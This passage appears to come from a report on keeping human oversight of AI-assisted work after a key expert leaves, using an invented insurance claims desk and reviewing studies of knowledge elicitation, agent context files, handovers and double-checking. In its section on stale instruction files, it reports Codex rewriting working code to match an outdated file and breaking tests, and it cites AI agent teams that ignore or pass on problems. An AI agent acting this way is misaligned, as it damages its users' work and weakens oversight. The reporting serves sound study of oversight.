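The interviews take time. Brown and colleagues cite a study of emergency commanders that needed more than 51 hours of interviews with 31 people, or about an hour and 40 minutes each, before any analysis. The interviewer also has to know the trade fairly well. But Brown and colleagues also cite a review of 20 studies, which found that basing training on this family of methods had a large benefit, about 0.87 standard deviations. Klein and MacGregor report that one set of interviews with paramedics produced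 a list of signs for recognising heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The list was then used as the basis for a training video.

They also admit that the cues behind fast, intuitive decisions were particularly hard to obtain. An insurer would most want those decisions explained, and the supervisor has less than two and a half minutes for each claim.

### Inferring the rule from many decisions

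Policy capturing models an expert's judgements without requiring the expert to explain them. An analyst collects many of these judgements, along with the cues, or pieces of information, that the expert could have used for each one. The analyst then uses regression to find the weights on those cues that best reproduce the judgements.

Suppose the supervisor rates 1,000 claims from 0 (no doubt) to 100 (certainly wrong). For each claim, the analyst records whether the form came by fax and whether the supplier updated the triage model that week. The regression gives roughly

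doubt = 10 + 40 × (faxed) + 20 × (recent update)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An emailed form in a quiet week gets 10, and a faxed form just after an update gets 70. The formula describes how she rates claims on average, even if she could not have said that a fax counts for twice as much as an update.

To find out whether her ratings are any good, the analyst needs to know how wrong each claim really was, for instance from a later recheck. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, uses the same cues to predict both the truth and the person's judgements. It breaks accuracy down as follows:

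r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All the terms are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

- **r** is her accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the truth.
- **Rₑ** is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- **Rₛ** is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her ratings. It is lower if she is inconsistent, or if she uses something the formula leaves out.
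- **G** is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. It is high when her weights lead to much the same predictions as the best ones.
- **C** is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of her ratings that the two formulas can't explain. It is positive if she picks up on something real that is missing from the formulas.

If Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0.2, the first part of the sum is 0.50 and the second is 0.09, so her accuracy is 0.59. If the insurer replaced her ratings with the formula that predicts them, accuracy would rise to G × Rₑ, or 0.72, because the formula applies her weights the same way every time.

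If C is 0.6, her accuracy rises to 0.76, which is higher than the copy's. With these figures, the two are equally accurate when C is about 0.5. C will tend to reflect any useful knowledge that the analyst hasn't thought to turn into a cue, so it's worth estimating C before anyone replaces her with a formula.

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that models of clinicians' judgements were, on average, more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a linear model of each clinician's judgements. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models.

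Most of the models' success came from adding up sensible cues consistently, rather than from extracting the clinicians' expertise and removing the noise. Dawes and Corrigan reported in 1974 that models with randomly chosen weights, as long as each had the right sign, averaged 0.30 on the same data. A model of an expert can therefore do well without containing much of what the expert knows.

Rare cases are the main weakness of policy capturing. Suppose three of the 1,000 claims carry the signature of someone who had died before the date on the form. The supervisor rates all three at 100. They were emailed in quiet weeks, so the formula gives them about 10. If the formula reproduces her other ratings exactly, it still accounts for 94% of the variation in her ratings, because three claims barely affect the total. An analyst who looked only at that percentage would think the formula had captured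 almost all of her judgement.

The analyst could add a cue for dead signatories, but only after learning that she looks for them. A smaller sample might not include any such claims. If they make up 0.3% of the total, a day's 200 claims have about a 55% chance of containing none. The insurer would do better to use policy capturing for her routine judgements and the critical decision method for the unusual ones, because an interview needs only one memorable case.

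### Letting an AI model explain the expert

Policy capturing assigns weights to cues that somebody chose beforehand. A language model can read the cases and describe the expert's judgement in ordinary sentences. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (August 2026, revised October 2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on maths tutoring.

They used 700 real conversations between tutors and pupils in the first five years of American primary school. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Other researchers had already asked expert teachers how they would reply to the same mistakes. Those researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

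Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with both the novice and the expert replies, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They compared five conditions:

- no guidance
- the three-step guide from the interviews with experts
- guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations
- guidance that it wrote from the conversations, in three steps
- guidance that it wrote from the conversations, in as many steps as it liked

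In the first study, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in 122 new conversations under each condition. In the second, the researchers recruited 500 Americans with no experience of tutoring maths, 100 for each condition, and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each person saw three worked examples and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o also graded all the replies from 0 to 10. In the first study it graded how useful and caring they were and how human they sounded. The main comparison in the second study left out how human they sounded.

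| Guidance | AI replies: gain over no guidance | Novices in group | Novices' replies: points below the expert's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| AI, without conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| AI, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| AI, from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices given the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts, and about half a point closer to them than novices given the guide from the interviews. The result is uncertain enough that these novices could still be somewhat worse than the experts. Replies the AI wrote itself using this guidance scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies.

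Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can say, as Polanyi argued, and that an AI model can put some of that knowledge into words for them. The first claim is harder to support than the second. Most of the novices' advantage was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The AI's guidance included separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the guide from the interviews listed "Encourage the student" as one of many options. The experts had evidently been able to put this advice into words, but it was easy to overlook in their guide.

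The format mattered too. When GPT-4o had to fit its guidance into three steps, like the experts' guide, novices did no better with it than with the experts' version. But format wasn't the only factor, because the guidance GPT-4o wrote without conversations had nine steps and also did no better than the experts' version. To improve on the experts' guide, the model seems to have needed both the example conversations and the freedom to choose its own structure.

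Another comparison in the paper casts some doubt on the claim about hidden expertise. The researchers gave GPT-4o general tips from two university websites on correcting students, and its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the experts' conversations. Replies based on the tips scored higher on caring, in one case clearly, while those based on the conversations scored clearly higher on usefulness, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. So the model probably learned something specific about teaching maths from the experts, but that isn't what helped the novices most.

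### Can an AI model grade the result?

GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first study and graded everything, so its grades might have been biased towards its own style. Cho and colleagues got similar results when they used a different company's model, Grok 4 Fast, as the grader. The first study's results also broadly held when they reran it from start to finish with two newer Claude models, although a much older one did worse with its own guidance than with the experts'.

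Eight people with tutoring experience also graded 40 of the replies. Their overall rankings had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's, which is fairly good, but the correlation for usefulness was only 0.54. The model's grades therefore broadly follow human opinion, but people might not have found the same half-point difference between the two groups of novices.

A more basic problem is that nobody measured whether pupils learned anything. If experts' replies score lower than an AI model's, we can't tell from the grades whether the model is a better tutor or whether the grades depend more on polite, complete sentences than on good teaching.

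An insurer can largely avoid this problem with a seeded-error test, because an accident date is either right or wrong. The insurer also has good reason not to use an AI grader, since models often make the same mistakes. If the grader misread the same blurred date as the document reader, it would mark a careful clerk wrong.

### How much is tutoring like oversight?

Tutors and overseers both look at someone else's work and decide how to respond, and both learn from experience which mistakes to expect. But every conversation in the tutoring data ended with a mistake, so the tutors didn't have to discover that something was wrong. Most of the claims supervisor's work is discovering this. An AI model that learned only from claims she had corrected might describe very well how she fixes a wrong date but give no useful account of how she notices that it is wrong.

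The records also differ, because a tutor's reply contains the expert's whole decision, while the supervisor's spreadsheet leaves out most of her checking. The insurer could still give an AI model several hundred claims with the original forms, the tools' outputs and her final decisions, including many that she approved. The model might detect that her corrections cluster on faxed forms, but it couldn't learn that she once rang an adjuster unless somebody had recorded the call.

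### Sending an AI interviewer round the company

Other people have some of the knowledge the claims desk needs. One adjuster may know why a certain garage's invoices look odd, and a former clerk may remember what went wrong after the last big update. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI agent that collects such fragments. The agent asks an employee a question, updates a document, criticises its own draft, and decides whether to continue or move on to someone the employee has mentioned.

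They tested it in 864 simulated runs in companies of 20 to 200 employees. The agent had to describe a data table, and knowledge of each column had spread like an infection from one fully informed employee to some of the others. The researchers report "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of runs, but this means only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent knew the column names from the start.

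Results on other measures were more mixed. An AI grader gave the descriptions 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence. The agent rated its own final descriptions 7.4 out of 10 on average, and lowered this to 6.7 when it could see the correct ones.

The most useful result is that the agent often produced a good description without reaching the employee who knew everything. But this worked because the knowledge had already spread among the employees. The supervisor has told nobody about most of her habits, so asking her colleagues would not recover them. An AI model also played all the employees, working from written notes of what each one knew. These simulated employees could put everything they knew into words, so the simulation tests whether an agent can find scattered facts, not whether it can help someone explain a skill. Zuin and colleagues are trying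 the agent with real employees at their own company and mention encouraging early results, but give no figures.

The insurer could reasonably use something like this to list what each adjuster knows. It should have the adjusters check the list, because the agent graded itself generously.

### Recording where a rule breaks

Once the insurer has drawn out a rule, it has to decide how to write it down. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations usually record when a rule applies but not the cases in which it failed, so anyone who has only the written rule, human or AI, will follow it too far. They propose a format called O-I-B-A-R, for OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. The supervisor's distrust of agreement between tools might look like this:

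| Part | Entry at the claims desk |
| --- | --- |
| OPEN: a judgement that could fail | If two tools give the same accident date, accept it. |
| IS: when it holds | One tool read the date from the customer's form and the other from a police report. |
| BUT: a real case where it failed | Both tools gave 8 March. Both had used the same extracted text, and the form said 3 March. |
| What changed between the two | Whether the tools had separate sources |
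| What to find out before acting | Where did each tool get the date? |
| ACTION | If the source is the same or unknown, open the form. |
| RESULT | Record what the form said and whether the rule needs to change. |

The BUT has to be a concrete failure. "The rule doesn't hold when the tools are unreliable" would only restate the rule in reverse, and a clerk wouldn't learn what to look for. Li and Zhao also suggest comparing cases that differ in one important way. If the two tools had different sources and the form was also blurred, nobody could tell which difference mattered.

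The format could make it clearer when a person has to step in. "Send her the claim if you can't tell where each tool got the date" is easier for a clerk to follow than "send complex cases to the supervisor", which leaves the clerk to guess which cases are complex. The format also provides a warning sign. If someone can explain fluently when a rule applies but can't recall a case where it failed, the rule may be a slogan rather than something they learned from experience.

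Li and Zhao give a calculation for when to stop looking for new exceptions. It uses the same arithmetic as rechecking a random sample of approved claims, but counts newly discovered factors instead of errors. The calculation assumes that people report failures honestly, and a permanent record with the supervisor's name on every mistake gives her a reason not to. A month with no new entries might mean the rules are complete or she has stopped reporting problems. The insurer could reduce this risk by keeping the record separate from her performance reviews.

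The proposal is sensible, but Li and Zhao have not yet tested whether it improves decisions. Their comparison with existing methods also suggests that most of its elements are not new. A good critical decision interview would produce much the same material, and the format's main contribution may be to make someone fill in the BUT.

### When a good explanation isn't the real reason

All these methods can produce a clear, convincing rule that isn't what the expert relies on. Brown and colleagues accept that people may invent reasons for their decisions in an interview, but reply that the interviews aren't meant to establish exactly what happened. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to understand how managers think, but an insurer that gives the rule to a new clerk needs to know whether it works.

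Suppose the supervisor says she opens the original form whenever it came by fax. She believes this, but she is reacting to blurred print, and most faxes are blurred. A regression that includes faxing but not blurring would also give faxing a large weight. An AI model that read her spreadsheet would probably write the same rule. The three methods would agree, but that would be weak evidence for the rule, for much the same reason that she distrusts agreement between her tools.

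Ordinary claims won't easily reveal the mistake. A hypothetical batch of 100 might contain 36 blurred faxes, 4 clear faxes, 3 blurred emails and 57 clear emails. If she behaves as in the test below, the fax rule would match about 89 of her decisions and a rule about blurring about 94, so both would look fine.

The insurer can separate the two rules by testing them on held-out cases, which nobody used to write either rule, where the rules disagree. In this invented test, the supervisor handles 20 claims of each kind without knowing what is being tested.

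| | Blurred print | Clear print |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fax | She opens the form for 19 of 20 | She opens the form for 3 of 20 |
| Email | She opens the form for 17 of 20 | She opens the form for 1 of 20 |

The fax rule now matches only 44 of her 80 decisions, while the blurring rule matches 72. Her explanation was sincere, but it was almost useless for predicting what she does with a clear fax or a blurred email.

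The held-out cases must include plenty in which she stepped in. If she approves 98% of claims, a rule that approves everything will match 98% of her decisions and catch no errors. The insurer should also score each rule separately on how often it predicts her decision and how many known errors it catches, because a rule can do well on one and badly on the other. Goldberg's models were slightly better than the clinicians at the diagnosis, even though they reproduced the clinicians' judgements imperfectly. The error score matters more if the insurer only wants fewer wrong payments, but an auditor who wants to know what the supervisor bases her approvals on needs the prediction score.

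Cho and colleagues measured something closer to the second, since they graded the quality of the replies. The expert teachers also replied to the mistakes in the new conversations, so the researchers could use their existing data to check whether the AI's guidance predicts those replies better than the guide from the interviews does. If it did, that would be better evidence that the model had found what the experts really know. Li and Zhao plan to test their own format on ordinary cases, on held-out cases near the limits of a rule, and on cases where a crucial fact is missing.

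A test like this can rule out false explanations without proving that the remaining one is true. The supervisor may be reacting to old paper forms rather than to blurring, and if all the blurred forms in the test were also old, both rules would get the same score. Somebody has to think of that possibility before they can look for a blurred new form to tell the two rules apart.

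## Can written records or a second person take over the oversight?

Once the insurer has drawn out the claims supervisor's rules and tested them, it still has to find out whether the desk can run without her. The study of the one-engineer project at a Brazilian bank suggested two safeguards, detailed documents and a second engineer, but tested neither. Nobody appears to have tested them directly on AI oversight. The closest evidence on records comes from software developers who write instructions for AI agents, and the closest evidence on a second person comes mostly from hospitals, nuclear security and research on automation.

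### A project with 26,000 lines of notes

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to write down what AI agents need to know about a project. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, built a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in 70 days of part-time work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code. An agent starts each session with no memory of the last one, so Vasilopoulos kept adding written context until it came to about 26,200 lines.

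| Layer | Length | What it contains | When an agent reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Constitution" | About 660 lines | Coding rules, known failures, and which specialised agent to consult about which files | Every session |
| 19 specialised agents | About 9,300 lines | Instructions for one area of work, with tables that pair a symptom with its cause and fix | When a task falls in that area |
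| 34 specification files | About 16,250 lines, including the search program | How each part of the simulation works | When a search turns them up |

Vasilopoulos mainly measured how much the agents used this material over 283 sessions. The specification for saving players' progress came up in 74 of them, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in that part of the program. Another file recorded the lessons from a shop screen that had needed repeated repairs, and an agent then built the next similar feature correctly on the first try. Vasilopoulos chose these cases, had no comparison project and was gaining experience throughout, so the paper makes no causal claims.

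The files contain some of what the developers in the earlier interviews seemed to keep in their heads, especially which mistakes to expect. Vasilopoulos's rule of thumb was to write down anything that needed explaining twice, which would suit the claims desk as well. Failed searches were also useful. Before a change to how the game hands out items, a search for the specification found nothing, which showed that nobody had documented that part of the program.

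It is much less clear that another person could take over using these files. Vasilopoulos doesn't report that anyone else used them and acknowledges that their value to a team is untested. Vasilopoulos also advises developers to write specifications for the agent, not for people. In the hardest debugging session, a specialised agent found three faults that five earlier attempts had missed, but Vasilopoulos had first narrowed down the problem by reading logs. A successor would inherit that agent's 915 lines of instructions but would still have to work out where it should look for faults.

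The files took one to two hours a week to maintain. Even so, at least twice, outdated files led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The code looked fine, and the errors showed up only in testing.

### Do context files improve an agent's work?

Two evaluations from 2026 compared agents with and without context files, and neither found a clear improvement in how often the agents succeeded.

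*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects whose developers had already written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files the agents generated lowered it by about 2%. Either change could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Costs rose by about a fifth because agents with a context file explored more and ran more tests.

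The agents paid attention to the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports a 60% compliance rate, but it used a stricter test of obedience, so the two results are compatible. General descriptions of the project were less useful, and agents given one did not reach the relevant code any sooner.

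Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 59% without and 57% with. The study was so small that it would often have missed even a 30-point difference. Khatri also found that, in the runs that nearly succeeded, the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information. In one case, the agent had the rule it needed to enforce but built the check incorrectly.

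A plain warning in a context file that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes did seem to help. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in roughly a quarter less time. Khatri noticed this only when looking for explanations afterwards, so it needs confirming. It makes sense, though, because an agent can't tell from reading a program how long its tests will take.

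These results may not fully apply to the claims desk. Most of what a coding agent needs is in the code, so a context file may have little to add. But the supervisor's best rules concern things that the tools' outputs don't show, such as that two of the tools read the same extracted text. The evaluations therefore give little reason to think that writing those rules down would be pointless.

### Helping an agent and informing a successor

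A context file might greatly improve an agent's work and still tell a new overseer little. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found that 26.3% had one of the two most common kinds of context file. Of the instructions in these files, 74.0% gave no reason. Only 10.8% of the projects with a file cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in it, and 8.3% addressed human contributors. AI models classified the statements and agreed only moderately with a human reviewer on some categories, so the figures are approximate. They are consistent with the suspicion, raised by the developer interviews, that people write these files mainly for the agent.

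An agent can often follow an instruction without knowing the reason for it, but someone deciding whether the instruction still applies needs to know the reason. An experiment with outdated files shows this fairly well. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the context file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might say "Use print() for progress messages" long after the team had switched to a different method. Although the line is phrased as a rule, it only describes what the code looked like when somebody wrote the line.

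The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed 17 times. According to Xu and Wu, agents follow the file because they receive it as an instruction and the code only as information, and AI companies train models to prioritize instructions.

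Xu and Wu then added a sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report every inconsistency. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed. In this experiment, however, the documentation was always what was out of date. If a careless change to the code had broken a rule that still mattered, the same instruction would presumably have led an agent to copy the mistake, so somebody still has to know which one is right. The instruction does make that person's job easier, because both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that included it, and each report identifies something to check.

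None of these studies gave the files to a person and asked them to take over the oversight. A company could check whether the files help a newcomer with the same kind of seeded-error test the claims desk gave its deputy.

### What a dashboard shows

A dashboard could show a successor what each agent is currently doing, which a file of rules can't. After interviewing developers who run several agents at once, Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, and tested it with 16 other developers at the same company. The tool helps people divide up the work, logs what each agent does, and shows which agents have finished, failed or asked a question. Each developer worked on six small tasks with the tool and six similar tasks without it, in varying order, with up to 20 minutes for each set.

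| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

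Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool and said they were much better at noticing when an agent needed them. The small rises in the last two rows were not statistically significant, but 16 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

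The experiment suggests that seeing more of the work doesn't necessarily help people judge it. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but an agent working on the wrong thing looks much like one doing well. One developer became "less likely to ask follow-up questions" when the tool displayed a plan, and another described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. We don't know whether they would have missed more errors, because participants didn't have to review the code and nobody measured how accurately they could. Almost all participants were also fairly new to running agents in parallel, so more experienced developers might have used the tool differently.

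A similar dashboard at the claims desk would help a replacement on the first morning by showing which claims were waiting and which letters had gone out, but it wouldn't show that "8 March" was wrong. Greater speed could make this worse, because if the supervisor handled 63% more claims in the same hours, she would have about 88 seconds for each instead of 144. Long and colleagues recommend giving people a quick way to get from the summary to the underlying evidence. At the claims desk, that would mean linking every date to the original form.

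### What happens in a good handover

Hospitals hand over work several times a day, and they have measured the results more carefully than most organisations. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied the I-PASS programme in the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months before the programme and six months afterwards, over a total of 10,740 admissions. A nurse looked for possible errors in records and staff reports, and two doctors classified them without knowing which period each case came from.

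Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions, while unpreventable harm hardly changed. This is some evidence that the programme caused the improvement, since a general change in patients' health or in record-keeping might have affected both kinds of harm. However, the study had no comparison group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved across the programme as a whole.

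The programme's name stands for what a doctor should cover about each patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points so that the departing colleague can correct any misunderstanding. The form was a small part of the effort. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised handovers for an hour in role play, and senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback. The hospitals also ran a publicity campaign to keep the practice going. Starmer and colleagues couldn't tell which parts mattered most, so their study doesn't show whether an organisation would benefit from copying the form alone.

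Handovers can improve without a measurable benefit to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that surgical teams still used the I-PASS format much more consistently 18 months later, but readmissions and the infections tracked in the study did not change significantly. Such events may be too rare, or depend too little on handovers, for a study of that size to detect a change. Keeping staff to the routine is also difficult, and *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the programme's most evident limitation.

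An insurer could use this format on days when the supervisor is away. She would tell the deputy which claims were most urgent, what remained to be done and what might go wrong, and the deputy would repeat it back. But a doctor at the end of a shift hands over facts about patients to someone who already knows medicine. The supervisor's successor needs the facts about the claims and also the ability to recognise a bad letter, and nobody can pass on that ability in the two and a half minutes per patient that these handovers took. The hospital results are good evidence for teaching people to hand over the current state of the work, but they provide little evidence about handing over expertise.

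### A new name beside the agent

Some software now requires every AI agent to have a responsible human. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which manages agents' identities and permissions in a company, an agent's owners handle its technical operation, while its sponsors are accountable for its purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it. Each agent must have at least one sponsor, who needs no technical access to it.

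If the sponsor leaves the company, responsibility passes to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's guidance. The company can set up workflows that email the manager and any co-sponsors about the change. Microsoft warns that without these workflows, the agent keeps the same permissions but the manager doesn't know they are now responsible for it. Microsoft's pages differ on how automatic the transfer is, since one lists it as a task within a workflow. A company would do well to test the process with a fictitious employee before relying on it.

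This solves a real problem, because somebody has to be able to decide that an agent should stop. At the claims desk, the head of claims would become the letter-writing assistant's sponsor on the day the supervisor left. They could learn this from the email, but not why she held back the letter about the water leak. If the head of claims had been the sponsor all along, the system would record no change when she left, even though the desk had lost the only person who could check the letters.

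The insurer could make the transfer more useful by requiring a handover first, as British rules do for senior managers in finance. The new sponsor would have to name the person who will check the agent's work, and that person would have to pass a short test with planted errors.

### A deputy who never does the job

Even if the deputy has read the notes, sat beside the supervisor for a year and passed the test, the insurer may find that after two years back in other work, the deputy can no longer take over from the supervisor.

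In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle. Those cases need the most skill, but people lose skill when they stop doing the routine work. Even experienced operators may be out of practice when they have to take control of a process they have only monitored for some time. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

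Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated system usually learned to do the job by hand, and that later ones won't have that experience. The supervisor may be able to sense a bad letter because she wrote thousands of letters herself before the insurer bought the letter-writing assistant. A deputy who has only reviewed the assistant's drafts could follow her notes faithfully and never develop the same sense.

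The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument about current AI. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. It recommends that overseers regularly practice without the system, as pilots do. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how quickly overseers lose their skills, so the right amount of practice is a guess.

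A deputy who takes over only occasionally gets little practice. If 2% of the desk's 200 daily claims contain an error, a deputy who covers one day a month will encounter about four errors. Those might all be misread dates, which would give the deputy no practice with bad letters. The insurer could plant a few extra errors of the rarer kinds and have the deputy write some letters from scratch.

### Does a second checker catch more?

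The insurer could avoid the practice problem by having both people check every claim. Hospitals have long double-checked medicines in a similar way. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that a second check reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often staff did the checks.

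Part of the reason may be how people carry out the second check. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines at a children's hospital and found that the second nurse almost never worked independently. Usually the first nurse had already told the second details such as the dose, so the second was confirming an answer instead of working one out. Where the hospital required double-checking, these checks did not clearly reduce errors compared with a single nurse's check. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches sensibly requires separate verification, but the nurse study suggests people may not do this when they are busy.

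The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that adding guards to nuclear sites can backfire. A single cause can defeat all the guards at once, and each extra guard is another person who might be a thief. Guards may also pay less attention if they assume a colleague will notice a problem, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. Sagan's argument doesn't establish how often extra protection fails.

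In the claims desk's invented test results, the supervisor missed 15% of the planted errors and the deputy with notes missed 40%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same error only 6% of the time (0.15 × 0.40). But the deputy learned from the supervisor's notes and might catch only errors that the supervisor would also catch, in which case the second check would add nothing. The table also shows what could happen if the supervisor relaxed because someone else was checking, and began to miss 30%.

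| Share of errors that both people miss | Their misses are unrelated | The deputy catches only what she catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She checks as carefully as before | 6% | 15% |
| She relaxes and misses 30% | 12% | 30% |

She let through 15% of errors when she worked alone. In the worst case, the insurer would pay for a second person and let through twice as many. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, and the insurer could estimate it by giving both people the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss. It should do this during normal double-checking, because she may be more careful if she thinks she is being tested alone.

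Research on AI agents offers a loose parallel. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks checked less than single agents did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as the safety lead did. AI agents don't get bored or resent extra work, so these findings aren't evidence about how two people would behave at the claims desk.

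### One person accountable at a time

These findings support the case for leaving the supervisor in sole charge. When one person answers for every letter, nobody can assume that a colleague has checked it. She applies one standard, and she can hold back a doubtful claim without persuading anyone. She is also better at the job than any deputy the insurer has, so any claim it gives to someone else is more likely to go wrong. This might be the best arrangement if she never took a holiday or left.

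But an insurer can keep one person accountable without leaving all the knowledge with that person. The supervisor and the deputy could take turns instead of checking the same claims. She would decide everything on most days, and the deputy would do so on the others, knowing that nobody else would catch a mistake. This gives the deputy real practice, and both are much less tempted to rely on a colleague because only one of them is on duty.

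Each day the deputy practises lets through about one extra error, because with four errors a day the supervisor would miss 0.6 on average and the deputy 1.6. Suppose that one practice day a month is enough to keep the deputy at that level, and that without practice the deputy would go back to missing 2.6 a day, as before the notes. Practice then adds 12 errors a year and prevents one on every day that the supervisor is away. It reduces the total number of errors if she is away for more than 12 days a year, and her annual holiday alone is probably longer than that.

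The insurer could reduce the drawbacks further by holding the deputy's letters overnight and letting the supervisor review a sample of the claims the next morning, starting from the original forms. The deputy shouldn't know which claims she will choose. When she disagrees with a decision, they should work out what she noticed and add it to the notes, with the reason.
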